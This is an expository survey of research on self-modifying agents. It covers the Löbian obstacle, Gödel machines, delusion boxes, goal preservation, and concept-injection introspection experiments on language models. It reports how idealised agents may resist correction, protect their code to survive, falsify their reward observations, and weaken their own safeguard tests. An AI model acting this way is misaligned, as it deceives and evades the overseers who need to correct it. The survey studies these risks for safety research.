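1. The successor acts only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. If T proves that an action is safe, then it is safe.
3. Therefore everything the successor does is safe.

The agent can establish the first line by reading the successor's source code. The second line requires T to prove "if T proves X, then X" for every relevant statement X. In 1955 Martin Löb showed that T can prove this only for statements X that it already proves.

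Löb's theorem follows from another result of Gödel's, that a consistent theory with enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves "if T proves X, then X".

1. Add to T the assumption that X is false, and call the result T*.
2. T* proves that T does not prove X. Otherwise X would be true, and T* contains the assumption that it is false.
3. A contradiction in T* would be a proof of X in T, by the usual method of assuming the opposite and deriving something absurd. So in proving that T does not prove X, T* has proved its own consistency.
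4. By Gödel's result, T* must therefore be inconsistent.
5. A contradiction in T* amounts to a proof of X in T, so T proves X.

If T proved "if T proves X, then X" for every X, it would prove every X, including that 0 equals 1. The agent can therefore rely on a successor's conclusion only where it can already reach that conclusion itself, so this form of trust is useless to it. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle. It is a different problem from some safe programs having no proof of safety, because even if T proves that each action the successor will ever take is safe, the agent still can't complete the general argument.

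### Applying the obstacle to Gödel machines

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, analysed a simplified relative of the Gödel machine. Their agent always has a fallback action, such as doing nothing. A component that the agent does not fully trust may suggest another action, together with a proof in T that it is at least as good as the fallback. A verifier checks the proof, and the agent takes the suggested action if the proof is valid and the fallback if it is not.

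Anyone who believes the theorems of T can see that this agent does at least as well as its fallback. To approve a successor with the same design, the agent has to repeat that reasoning inside T, which requires the premise that T's theorems are true. If T is ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, the premise is missing and the agent cannot approve even an obviously safe successor. If the designers add the premise to T as an axiom, then by Löb's theorem T proves that every possible action is at least as good as the successor's fallback, so the verifier can approve anything.

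A Gödel machine is essentially an agent of this kind whose fallback is to remain a Gödel machine. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that it cannot justify switching to another Gödel machine with the same axioms, because it would have to prove that those axioms are consistent.

This casts doubt on Schmidhuber's suggestion that it may be easy to prove the value of doubling the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher. Finding proofs sooner helps only if the rewrites they support are improvements, and a Gödel machine cannot prove in general that its own axioms support only such rewrites. If the axioms contained a hidden contradiction, a faster searcher might reach a disastrous rewrite earlier.

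Fallenstein and Soares also find a problem with how the machine assesses its unchanged program. To prove that a switch is better than carrying on, the machine has to show that the unchanged program will not do even better. But it can't rule out that its axioms are inconsistent. If they are, the unchanged program might find a faulty proof that happens to make it adopt the best possible policy. Fallenstein and Soares infer that the machine cannot prove that any action is strictly better than the fallback.

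The lever example suggests that this is too strong. There, the machine could prove that any delay would lose at least one press, no matter how good a program it adopted later. It could also predict exactly what the short program would do, because that program searched for no proofs. So a Gödel machine can sometimes justify a switch to a program simple enough for it to predict. The obstacle affects switches to programs that will go on reasoning and rewriting themselves, which recursive self-improvement requires.

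### The procrastination paradox

Trusting a successor can also go wrong without any technical result about proofs. Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent whose only goal is that someone or something presses a certain button, no matter when. At each step the agent can press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, it faces the same choice at the next step with the same source code. Suppose that it trusts its future reasoning completely. It can then argue as follows:

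1. At the next step, the agent will either press the button or do nothing.
2. If it does nothing, it will have proved that the button will still be pressed eventually.
3. Whatever it proves is true.
4. So the button will be pressed in either case, and it is fine to do nothing now.

The same argument works at every step, so each version of the agent relies on the next to press the button, and none ever does. Yudkowsky had described this procrastination paradox in 2013.

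An agent that reasons in ZFC lacks the third line, so it cannot approve doing nothing. It takes its fallback action instead, which in this example is to press the button. The Löbian obstacle prevents the paradox here, and any method for getting around the obstacle has to avoid bringing the paradox back.

### Trusting a weaker theory

The simplest solution is for each agent's successor to use a slightly weaker theory. Let T₀ be ZFC. Let T₁ be ZFC plus axioms stating that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same for T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, because T₇ includes the premise that T₆'s theorems are true. Löb's theorem does not apply, because no theory in the chain includes that premise about its own theorems.

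The agent loses some of its reasoning power at each rewrite, and after seven rewrites it reaches T₀ and can't use the argument again. A chain that starts at T₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀ lasts longer but still runs out. In Fallenstein and Soares's model, deciding to stay the same also counts as a rewrite, into an identical agent. An agent that had to justify those decisions in the same way would use up its chain even while nothing changed.

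Fallenstein found a different sequence of theories, with no last member. Each theory proves that the next one is right about a certain class of statements, so an agent can justify any number of rewrites. The statements must have the form "for every time t, a certain condition holds up to t", where a computer could check the condition for each t. "Up to time t, the AI has not destroyed the world" qualifies if the environment is computable. Some comparisons of expected reward also qualify if later rewards count for less and all the quantities are computable.

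The agent no longer trusts its successor's other conclusions. "Someone will eventually press the button" lacks the required form, because no check up to a particular time could refute it.

### Trust with a parameter

Another method lets the agent and its successor use the same theory. The theory contains a symbol κ, which stands for an unspecified whole number, and a rule that if κ is greater than 0 and the theory proves a statement about κ, then that statement is true of κ − 1.

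An induction on κ shows that the rule is safe. When κ = 0, the rule has no effect, so everything the theory proves is true for 0 if the ordinary axioms are true. This makes the rule correct for κ = 1, so everything the theory proves is true for 1 as well, and the same step works for 2 and every later number. The rule avoids Löb's theorem because the statement the agent accepts is slightly different from the one its successor proves.

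Suppose an agent acts only if it can prove "there will be no disaster in the next κ steps". A successor with the same theory will follow the same policy. The agent can therefore conclude that there will be no disaster for κ − 1 steps after the successor takes over. If it can also show that the handover is safe, it has covered all κ steps and can approve the successor. The successor can do the same with its own successor, without limit.

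The rule also blocks procrastination. To do nothing, an agent would have to prove "the button will be pressed within κ steps". For κ = 0, this means that the button will be pressed immediately, which is false if the agent does nothing.

In exchange, the agent never learns how large κ is. It can prove safety for κ steps, but it cannot prove that there will never be a disaster. People outside the system can draw that conclusion, because they can see that the argument works for every value of κ.

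### Probability in place of proof

Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute introduced in 2016, does not require certainty. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them, and revises those probabilities as the computation continues. One of its properties is a kind of self-trust. Roughly, on the assumption that its future probability for a statement will be above 90%, its present probability for that statement is at least about 90%.

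The sentence "the algorithm's probability for this sentence tomorrow will be below 50%" shows why the qualification "about" is necessary. If we assume that tomorrow's probability is 50% or more, the sentence is false, so the algorithm should give it a probability of 0, but exact self-trust would require at least 50%. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this conflict by replacing the sharp boundary at 50% with a gradual one, so that a probability very close to 50% counts as only partly above it.

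The self-trust property holds only in the limit, as the algorithm runs for longer and longer, so the method offers no guarantee for any particular day. The known algorithm is also much too slow for practical use. The property concerns only beliefs, so an agent needs further rules to get from trusting its future beliefs to approving its future actions.

Using probabilities does not solve the procrastination paradox either. Fallenstein and Soares report that an earlier probabilistic system, which Paul Christiano and others designed to avoid the Löbian obstacle, suffers from the paradox in almost the same form as proof-based systems.

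*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically. Armstrong did not show that such agents would preserve their design in their successors. The paper sketches basic results of that kind for agents that maximise expected utility, using several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before making its observations. Such an agent approves a successor because it expects good results on average, so it can make changes that a Gödel machine would have to skip, but it does so without the proof that was meant to make each change safe.

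## Idealised agents that may rewrite their own goals

A Gödel machine may replace its utility function only with one that scores higher under the old one. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2008) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems in general will tend to protect their utility functions from modification, unless their designers explicitly counteract this. Suppose an agent's only goal is to make paperclips, and it could rewrite itself to make staples instead. The rewritten agent would make few paperclips. The present agent compares the two futures by counting paperclips, so it rejects the change, even though the rewritten agent would prefer staples.

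This argument assumes that the agent can foresee how a rewrite will affect its later behaviour and that it judges that behaviour by its current goals. Omohundro also expected most agents to prevent corruption of whatever measures their success. Two papers from 2011 suggest that whether they do so depends heavily on what their goals are about.

### Agents that can falsify their own observations

Theories of ideal agents usually place the agent outside its environment. The two exchange actions and observations, but the environment has no access to the agent's program. Real programs, however, run on machines that are part of the world. *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011) therefore studies agents that can modify their own code in an environment that can read it. The agents are based on AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, which considers every computable environment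 that fits its history, gives simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected utility. AIXI needs unlimited computing power, so it is useful for studying what an agent would do if it made no mistakes in reasoning.

Orseau and Ring's Simpleton Gambit is an offer of extremely high reward to an agent if it rewrites itself into a program that always takes the same default action. An agent that maximises reward accepts, which is the right decision by its own standard if the offer is genuine. LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* adds that an agent that accepts because it mistakenly believes it has received this offer ends up with very little, and can no longer do anything about it.

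In the other paper, *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau study agents that can also deceive themselves. They place a device called the delusion box between the environment and the agent's senses. At each step the agent chooses an ordinary action and a program for the box. The program can pass on the observations unchanged or replace them with anything the agent likes. They compare four agents that differ mainly in their utility functions.

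The reward-seeking agent maximises a reward between 0 and 1 that arrives as part of each observation. It programs the box to report a reward of 1 every time, and will do so even if it is not certain that the box exists. Let P be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and r the average reward it expects if the box exists but it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least P per step. Not using it is worth at most Pr + (1 − P), even if the agent would get the full reward in a world without a box. So the agent will use the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r), if not sooner. If r is 0.5, this threshold is two-thirds.

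The goal-seeking agent gets utility once, when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and this utility halves with each step of delay. Suppose three particular observations would show this, but getting them honestly would take ten steps. Faking them gives a utility of 2⁻³ if the box works, while the honest route gives 2⁻¹⁰. The agent therefore tries the box once P, the probability that the box works, exceeds 2⁻⁷, which is less than 1%.

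The prediction-seeking agent gets utility for each observation it predicts correctly. It programs the box to produce a simple sequence, because it might mispredict observations of the real world. This agent and the goal-seeker have to replace their real observations, so they can no longer observe the real world. The reward-seeker can falsify the reward and leave the rest of its observations intact.

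Only the knowledge-seeking agent has no lasting use for the box. Its utility rises when its observations rule out possible environments, and an observation it wrote itself rules out nothing new. Orseau says in MIRI's *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013) that an agent can fake rewards but not knowledge, because it already knows whatever it would put into the box. He also admits that the 2011 version worked only in environments without randomness. In others, it might treat noise as information and watch an untuned television forever. At the time, he and two colleagues were finishing a design for random environments that he said avoided this flaw.

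Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeker may be the best basis for a generally intelligent machine, because it behaves as its designers intended. This seems to me a weak recommendation, because its designers intended it only to learn, so it would have no reason to avoid an informative experiment that harmed people. Their case is also incomplete because they offer arguments rather than full proofs, and the argument about the box covers an agent that already knows its environment.

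None of these agents changes its utility function, so Omohundro's argument about goal preservation does not rule out their using the box. The reward-seeker's utility depends only on what it observes, so a false reward is as good to it as a real one. An agent that cared about the number of actual paperclips would gain nothing from a false image of them. Ring and Orseau note that even a Gödel machine could prove that falsifying an input is an improvement, if its axioms count that input as reward.

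### Survival as the only remaining goal

Ring and Orseau then let the environment write to the agent's code as well as read it. A reward-seeker with a working delusion box already receives the maximum reward at every step, and the main threat to that reward is a change to its code. They compare the reward-seeker with a survival agent, whose utility is 1 while its code is unchanged and 0 otherwise. In a simplified case, where the only possible change turns the agent into a simpleton that always receives 0 reward, the ideal versions of the two agents behave identically. The reward-seeker keeps its code and utility function intact, much as Omohundro predicted, but no longer does anything its designers wanted.

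The goal-seeker might first make it safe to use the box by hiding, removing threats or negotiating. The prediction-seeker has a dilemma, because watching for threats exposes it to observations it may fail to predict. The knowledge-seeker also protects its code, since it needs its intelligence to keep learning, but survival alone does not meet its goal.

Even an agent designed to survive may learn too little about its surroundings. Ring and Orseau describe an environment in which a certain action deletes the agent's program for one step and then restores it. Once the survival agent considers this environment likely enough, it never tries the action again, so it will not find out if the danger later disappears.

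### Three ways to value a future self

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) asked when an agent would want to rewrite itself. In their example, an agent plays chess through a text interface and receives rewards for legal moves and for winning. Because of a bug, it can also type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether the agent uses the command depends on how it values a future in which it has been rewritten.

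- A **hedonistic** agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have at that time.
- An **ignorant** agent uses its present utility function and assumes that its present policy, its way of choosing actions, will stay in control.
- A **realistic** agent also uses its present utility function, but it predicts what the rewritten agent would actually do.

Suppose the chess agent has two actions. Both make the same good move now, but one leaves the utility function unchanged permanently and the other sets it to a constant 1. Good play earns 0.6 per step by the original utility function. After the rewrite, the agent rates every move equally, so it plays carelessly and earns only 0.1 per step by the original function. Each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, so the weights (1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on) add up to 10, with 1 for the first step and 9 for all the later steps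 together.

| Agent | Value of leaving the utility function alone | Value of rewriting it | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hedonistic | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | 1 × 10 = 10 | Rewrite |
| Ignorant | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | Either |
| Realistic | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | 0.6 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.5 | Leave alone |

The ignorant agent is indifferent to rewriting itself because it expects to keep playing well afterwards. If typing the command brought an extra 0.01 in some other way, the agent would type it. Measured by the original utility function, an agent that rewrites itself gets 1.5, whatever it expected.

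*Universal agents and utility functions* describes another possibility, in which the agent judges its whole history by the goals it has at the end. This does not protect the original goal either, since the chess agent could again get the maximum utility by making its final utility function always return 1.

Everitt and colleagues prove a general result for each of their three agents. For the hedonistic agent, the best policy is always to choose a utility function that returns 1, if one is available. After that, its actions no longer affect its score. In the worst case, its only goal is to survive and keep receiving that score, but it might equally be indifferent to being switched off.

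The ignorant agent calculates the same value whichever successor it chooses. The proof assumes that the agent's beliefs, utility function and possible policies do not depend on past modifications. Such an agent does not try to change itself, but it may do so by accident, like a Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its computer.

The theorem about realistic agents is the most reassuring. If the agent's initial policy is the best possible by the realistic standard, every later policy it adopts will act just as well by the original utility function. The agent gives every possible observation at least a small probability, so adopting a policy that would act worse after any of them would lower the value it expects. An agent that always takes the best action will therefore reject such a policy, and by induction so will its successors. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as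 making its code faster, or adopt a policy that would act badly in situations that never arise.

These agents need not search for proofs about their successors, so they avoid the Löbian obstacle. But the theorem assumes that the agent finds the best action every time and knows exactly which actions will rewrite it and how. It also covers only changes to the agent. Everitt and colleagues warn that the chess agent might leave its utility function alone and hack the chess program to report a win. A realistic agent would count this as success because its utility is the reward it receives, so it could still use a delusion box.

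The theorem does not cover ordinary learning. A program that updates its estimates by a fixed rule follows a single policy throughout, because the rule determines what it will do after any history of observations. In this framework, a neural network whose weights change during training has not necessarily modified itself, but it would if it replaced its own training rule.

### The cost of keeping a goal

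A realistic agent protects its utility function even if its designers wrote the wrong one. If they try to correct the mistake, the agent resists because it judges the change by its current, mistaken utility function. Researchers call willingness to accept correction "corrigibility".

Agents that learn what people value pose a similar problem. If learning changes the utility function, a realistic agent has a reason to rewrite itself so that it stops learning. Designers could instead use a fixed utility function that depends on what people turn out to want. Evidence about people's wishes would then change the agent's beliefs but not its goal. However, the designers would have to decide in advance what counts as evidence, and the agent would protect that decision too.

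Designers often make an agent try random actions now and then so that it can discover errors in its model of the world. Everitt and colleagues also note that a realistic agent may remove the code for this exploration, because a random action usually looks worse than the best one the agent knows. An agent with a wrong model could then lose its main chance of correcting it.

### Goals that depend on a model of the world

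Even an agent that never edits its utility function may lose its goal when it learns. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) considers agents whose goals refer to things in their model of the world, or ontology. If such an agent replaces its model with a better one, its goal may no longer be well defined. The agent has to resolve this before it can plan, and de Blanc argues that it needs a well-defined procedure for doing so.

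For example, suppose a heating controller models a room as either warm or cold. Its utility function U assigns 1 to warm and 0 to cold. The controller then adopts a model that describes the air temperature at every point in the room. This model has no state called "warm" or "cold", so U doesn't assign a value to any of the new model's states.

An obvious solution is to translate each state s of the new model into a state f(s) of the old one, and use U(f(s)) as the new utility function. But several translations agree with everything the controller has observed so far. For example, if the old model didn't distinguish a room's average temperature from the temperature at the thermometer, one translation could classify the room as warm when the average is above 18 degrees, and another when the temperature at the thermometer is. These give different results when the air is 30 degrees near the ceiling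 and 10 degrees near the floor, where the thermometer is, and the average is about 20.

This is the symbol grounding problem applied to goals. The old model connected the word "warm" in the utility function to the room. When the controller discards that model, the connection breaks, even though the text of the utility function stays the same. An agent that can read its source code can check that nobody has altered its goal, but it can't learn from this check what the goal refers to. Sloman argued that a theory leaves the meaning of its terms partly open, because more than one world may fit it. An agent with a new model has to settle some of the meanings that the old model left open.

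Omohundro's argument does not help the agent choose a translation. The agent is supposed to compare possible successors by its present utility function, but U has no value for the new states until the agent has chosen f. People have some advantage because they can ask what they wanted the warmth for. The controller's designers probably wanted the occupants to be comfortable, which would favour a translation that takes the cold floor into account, but U contains nothing about comfort.

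Everitt and colleagues' agents avoid this problem because their utility functions score histories of actions and observations, and a history's score does not depend on the model the agent uses to explain it. But if the score depends only on observations, the agent can raise it with a delusion box, which falsifies what the agent observes. Everitt and colleagues point out that a utility function can also take actions into account, so designers could penalise the use of the box. They would then have to recognise every action that falsifies observations, which is difficult without a model of the world. A goal about the world itself is harder to satisfy with false observations, but it has to be translated each time the agent improves its model.

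### Small mistakes with lasting effects

The theorem about realistic agents depends on the agent choosing perfectly at every step. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) shows that the result fails for agents with limited rationality. The paper considers agents that do not always choose the best action, have values somewhat different from human ones, model the environment inaccurately, or give the wrong weight to the future. Self-modification may make such an agent's performance deteriorate exponentially, and an agent that began with the right goals may gradually lose them.

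Suppose the chess agent values the future realistically but ignores any difference in value smaller than 0.01. If it cannot modify itself, it makes a new choice at every step and gives up at most 0.01 each time. With the same weights as before, these losses add up to at most 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, out of a possible 6.

Now suppose the agent can install a program that plays well for 59 steps and carelessly from then on. Careless play loses 0.5 per step, which adds up to 5 when valued at step 60. At the first step, that loss is weighted by 0.9⁵⁹, or about 0.002, which makes it just under 0.01. The agent therefore cannot distinguish the two programs and may install the bad one. By step 60 the loss is 5 out of 6, but the program that would have rejected such a loss has been replaced. The loss that the agent can overlook grows exponentially with the delay, by a factor of 1/0.9 per step.

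A perfectly rational agent would reject this program, because even a tiny loss counts against it. A real system should not accept a change that is hard to reverse just because it looks only slightly worse than the best option. The example also suggests requiring the original agent to renew its approval every ten steps. The agent would then reject the bad program at the first renewal, because the careless play would be ten steps closer and the loss would appear to be about 0.03, too large to ignore. This precaution requires the original agent to remain intact and to have the authority to overrule its successor.

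Errors in goals may be harder to correct than errors in choosing actions. If an agent installs a successor with slightly different values, the successor judges the next change by those values. A series of small changes can therefore move the agent's values far from the original ones, even though each version approved of the next.

Tětek and colleagues also use "self-modification" to mean more than editing code. An agent might change its future behaviour by influencing its operator or exploiting a bug in its environment, so preventing it from writing to its own files would not remove the problem.

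### Improvements that make learning harder

An agent may also damage its ability to learn by accepting changes that really do raise its score. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) call this the utility-learning tension in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*. In one of their examples, a program learns to label points on a line as positive or negative. It fits a polynomial to labelled points and uses the polynomial's sign to label new ones. The program can also raise the maximum degree it allows for the polynomial.

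A straight line, which has degree 1, can change sign only once, so it can match any labels on two points but not the pattern positive, negative, positive on three. A polynomial of degree d can match any labels on d + 1 points. With degree 19, the program can match every label on 20 examples, even labels chosen by coin toss, so a perfect fit is no evidence that it will label the next point correctly. But raising the degree never makes the best fit to the existing examples worse, so a program that judges changes by this fit has no reason to stop raising it.

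Learning theorists measure this flexibility by the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family of rules can label in every possible way. For polynomials of degree up to d, it is d + 1. A finite VC dimension guarantees that some number of examples is enough to find, with high probability, a rule close to the best in the family, whatever process generates the data. No number of examples is enough for every such process if the VC dimension is infinite.

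Wang and colleagues apply this classical result to all the rules that an agent could reach by modifying itself. They prove that the guarantee holds if and only if this combined family has a finite VC dimension. It is not enough for each version of the agent to have a finite VC dimension. For example, polynomials of any fixed degree have a finite VC dimension, but polynomials of all degrees together have an infinite one.

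The theorem assumes that the examples are drawn independently from an unchanging source. It concerns the number of examples needed, not the computing time, and initially treats changes to one part of the agent at a time. If several parts change together, the limit must apply to everything they can reach in combination. Changing only how the agent searches a fixed family does not affect the limit, nor does moving the program to another general-purpose computer. However, restricting the program to a small fixed memory can destroy its ability to learn.

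Learning may still succeed beyond the limit. Modern neural networks often do much better than worst-case theory predicts, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Learning theory also has weaker guarantees for some infinite families, such as polynomials of all degrees, in which the number of examples needed depends on how complicated the correct rule is. The agents in the model accept any change they can prove will raise their utility immediately, whereas a Gödel machine counts all its later reward. If its axioms are true, it would not accept a change that lost it more reward through worse learning than it gained.

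### Two tests for each change

Wang and colleagues propose accepting a change only if it passes two tests. The new version must do clearly better on validation data held out from training. It must also stay within a family of rules that the designers fixed in advance, and the family's VC dimension must stay below a limit that depends on the amount of training data.

Suppose there is enough validation data that, with high probability, the measured error of every rule in the family is within 2 percentage points of its true error. If the designers want each change to reduce the true error by at least 1 point, they should require the measured error to fall by 5 points, which allows for an error of 2 points in each measurement. For example, if the measured error falls from 20% to 15%, the old version's true error is at least 18% and the new version's is at most 17%. The designers can use the same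 validation data for many changes because the 2-point margin applies to the whole family at once. Reusing the data no longer works if anyone uses the validation results to adjust the family or the thresholds.

The rule for accepting changes also limits how long the agent can keep improving. If its true error starts at 30% and the best rule in the family has an error of 10%, the agent can accept at most 20 changes that each gain at least 1 percentage point. To improve further, it needs a larger family, which requires more data to keep the guarantee useful. The pace of improvement therefore depends partly on how quickly the agent gets new evidence.

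The tests protect the agent only while they stay in force. An agent that optimises for a higher score has an incentive to weaken them, much as H59 increased its worth by altering Eurisko's records. Wang and colleagues suggest making the tests unchangeable, enforcing them from outside, or requiring every change to the tests to preserve the same limit. They do not claim to have solved the problem of protecting these safeguards themselves.

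The second test is much harder to apply to a coding agent than limiting the degree of a polynomial. Such an agent may add tools, memory and a planner, and nobody has a good general way to calculate the flexibility of the combination. It also collects much of its own data, so its examples are not independent draws from a fixed source. The theory still explains why passing the same visible tests after many rounds of edits is weak evidence of improvement. The agent may just have tried enough versions of itself to find one that fits those tests.

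*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies the argument to safety training. Human feedback and written principles are also limited evidence from which a system must learn how to behave in new situations. If self-modification makes the system too flexible, it may satisfy every correction in the cases people have shown it and still behave badly elsewhere. Unlike Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent, which resists correction because correction would interfere with its goal, such a system could accept every correction without learning what people meant by it.

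## Language models that report on their own states or write their own weight updates

Everitt and colleagues' realistic agents have exact information about which actions will rewrite them and how. A language model has far less information about itself, because it does not normally read the weights that determine its behaviour. Experiments since 2025 suggest that a model can sometimes detect changes in its internal activity and can learn to write useful training data for itself.

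### What a language model can find out about itself

A language model receives text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. For each prediction, the computer combines numbers that represent the tokens with the model's weights, one network layer at a time. The weights are not among the tokens, so the model uses them without reading them. People likewise think with the connections between their brain cells but cannot list them.

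In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues consider it infeasible to put a model's weights into its input. A model with seven billion weights would need at least seven billion tokens, far more than any current model accepts. An agent with access to the weights file could read a few numbers at a time but would learn little from them.

A model can also get information about itself from its training text, which includes descriptions of language models, and from its context, meaning the conversation so far. A model that keeps mentioning bread can detect this from its earlier answers, but so can a person reading them.

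The third possible source is the model's activations, the temporary numbers that the network computes as it processes text. Later layers take the activations of earlier layers as input, and the calculation for each token can draw on those for previous tokens, so information about the network's present activity reaches the layers that produce its words. It is hard to tell from conversation whether the model uses this information to describe itself, because it could be imitating the many people in its training text who describe their thoughts.

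### Concept injection

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, addressed this problem by putting a known pattern into a model's activations and checking whether the model's report changed. Anthropic first announced the work in October 2025 in *Signs of introspection in large language models*. The main experiment went as follows with the word "bread".

1. Lindsey recorded the activations at one layer when the model received the request "Tell me about bread", and subtracted the average for other words. The difference is a vector, or list of numbers, that represents bread.
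2. He told the model that he could inject "thoughts" into its network and would do so in half of the trials. He then asked whether it detected one and what it was about.
3. While the model processed the question and wrote its answer, he added the bread vector, multiplied by a chosen strength, to the activations at that layer.
4. Another model checked whether the answer was coherent, claimed a detection, named bread, and claimed the detection before mentioning bread.

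The last requirement matters because a strong bread vector makes a model write about bread, and the model could then identify the odd word just by reading its own output.

Lindsey tested nine Claude models, from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Opus 4.1, with 50 words. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 did best. Opus 4.1 met all the requirements in about 20% of trials when the injection was at its most effective strength and at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network. None of the nine models claimed a detection in 100 trials without an injection.

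Even the best model failed in most trials. Weak injections often had no effect on its answers, while very strong ones made them incoherent. After an injection of "ocean", one answer was "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

To test whether an injection simply made the model more likely to say yes, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions to which the answer was no. He found no increase in positive answers. He also tested whether the vector made the model more likely to talk about bread, with the claimed detection serving only as a way to bring it up. When he used a prompt that let the model name any concept if it detected nothing, the model still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials.

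Performance depended heavily on the prompt. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the injected concept. Models that had completed only their initial training on text claimed to detect a concept no more often when one had been injected than when none had.

### Changing what a model says it intended

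In another experiment, Lindsey gave the model a sentence, asked which word came to mind, and replaced its answer with an unrelated word such as "bread". When he asked whether it had meant to say that word, the model usually called it an accident. If he also added the vector for "bread" to the activations for the earlier sentence, without telling the model, it more often claimed that it had meant to say "bread", and sometimes made up a reason.

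Adding the vector after the forced answer did not have this effect. The model therefore seems to use its earlier activations, not just the text, when it judges whether a word was its own. The experiment also shows that this judgement can be wrong, because the model had never chosen "bread".

The most effective layer was just over halfway through the network, earlier than in the main experiment. Lindsey takes this as a sign that the two abilities use different mechanisms, each perhaps quite narrow.

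### Detecting a change without identifying it

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the main experiment on two large open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. Depending on the layer, 3.6% to 53.9% of Qwen's usable answers claimed a detection, but at most 13.9% named the right concept. The highest rates for Llama were 31.7% and 12.9%. Neither model gave a false alarm without an injection, but there were only 30 such trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama. A model with a true false-alarm rate of 5% would still have about a one in five chance of giving none in 30 trials.

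Qwen named a specific wrong concept 4,733 times, and 3,542 of those answers were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. Wrong guesses tended to be common words for concrete, pleasant things, whatever the injected concept was. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is. On this view, a correct answer comes later, when the injected vector pushes the model towards talking about the concept.

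Three further experiments support their explanation. In the first, they replaced the model's initial "Ok" with the concept itself, for example "Bread". This raised Qwen's identification rate by up to 17.7 percentage points but its detection rate by at most 11.4. In the second, they stopped the injection before the answer began. Detection barely changed, but the model mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection was at later layers. In the third, they measured how many words Qwen wrote before naming a concept. It wrote about 12 words before a wrong guess. Before a correct one, it wrote about 15 when the injection was at an early layer and about 43 when it was at a later one.

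Lindsey finds it unremarkable that a model injected with a bread vector goes on to talk about bread, and thinks the model's initial detection of the vector is what needs explaining. But his 20% success rate counts only answers in which the model both detected the vector and named its concept, so if Lederman and Mahowald are right, it combines two different abilities.

In the controls, strong injections at the layer where detection was most common led Qwen to claim in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands. It also agreed in 16.3% of coherent answers that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Both rates were lower than its detection rate for injections into itself at that layer. At many other layers, however, Qwen reported injections into another model about as often as injections into itself. Some of its apparent detections therefore probably reflect only a tendency to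 say yes to such questions.

A model can also detect an injection without reporting it in its written answer. Lederman and Mahowald examined trials in which the models answered no. They used a method that converts each layer's activations into a provisional prediction. In the middle layers, the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection, but later layers suppressed this increase. Injections had the opposite effect on ordinary questions whose answer was no, so a general bias towards yes does not explain the result.

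*Latent Introspection* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers add a vector representing a concept while the model processes earlier text, then remove it before the model writes anything. According to Lederman and Mahowald, traces of the injected concept persist and distinguish it from others on a list. They object that a trace can make a word more likely without the model recognising why.

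### What detection consists of

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts that models can detect injections and asks whether this is introspection. A model might represent its own state as unusual, or it might react to an irregularity and report it without representing it as part of itself. Similarly, someone who hears a wrong note in a familiar song notices something about the song, not about their own hearing.

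Lindsey defines introspective awareness as a report that is accurate, depends causally on the state it describes, does not rely on reading the model's own output, and comes from an internal representation of that state. He acknowledges that he did not directly demonstrate the last condition. He suggests that the models may have an anomaly detector, which would have to be fairly sophisticated because normal activity differs from one prompt to another. Such a detector would explain his results under either interpretation.

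Training can greatly improve detection. Rivera and Africa fine-tuned, or further trained, Qwen2.5-32B for this task. According to *Can LLMs Introspect?*, the resulting model detected 95.5% of injections with no false alarms. But the training may have created a special mechanism for the task, so the result is weak evidence about other models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, by Macar, Yang and colleagues, reports moderate detection rates and no false alarms across varied prompts in models without such fine-tuning. Detection was strongest when the models answered as the assistant character they learn to play after initial training.

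### One direction of causal connection

3-Lisp's description of itself is causally connected to the system, so a change in either one changes the other. Concept injection provides evidence for one direction of this link in language models. The experimenter changes the activations and keeps the question the same, so any resulting difference in the report must come from the activations. This is much stronger evidence than a correlation would be. But the link is unreliable, and if Lederman and Mahowald are right, it conveys little more than that something is unusual.

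A language model's report on its own state does little to control that state. If a model wrongly writes "I am thinking about bread", the sentence becomes part of its context and may make later words about bread more likely, as a user's sentence about bread could. Neither sentence controls the network the way a 3-Lisp program's continuation controls the rest of its calculation.

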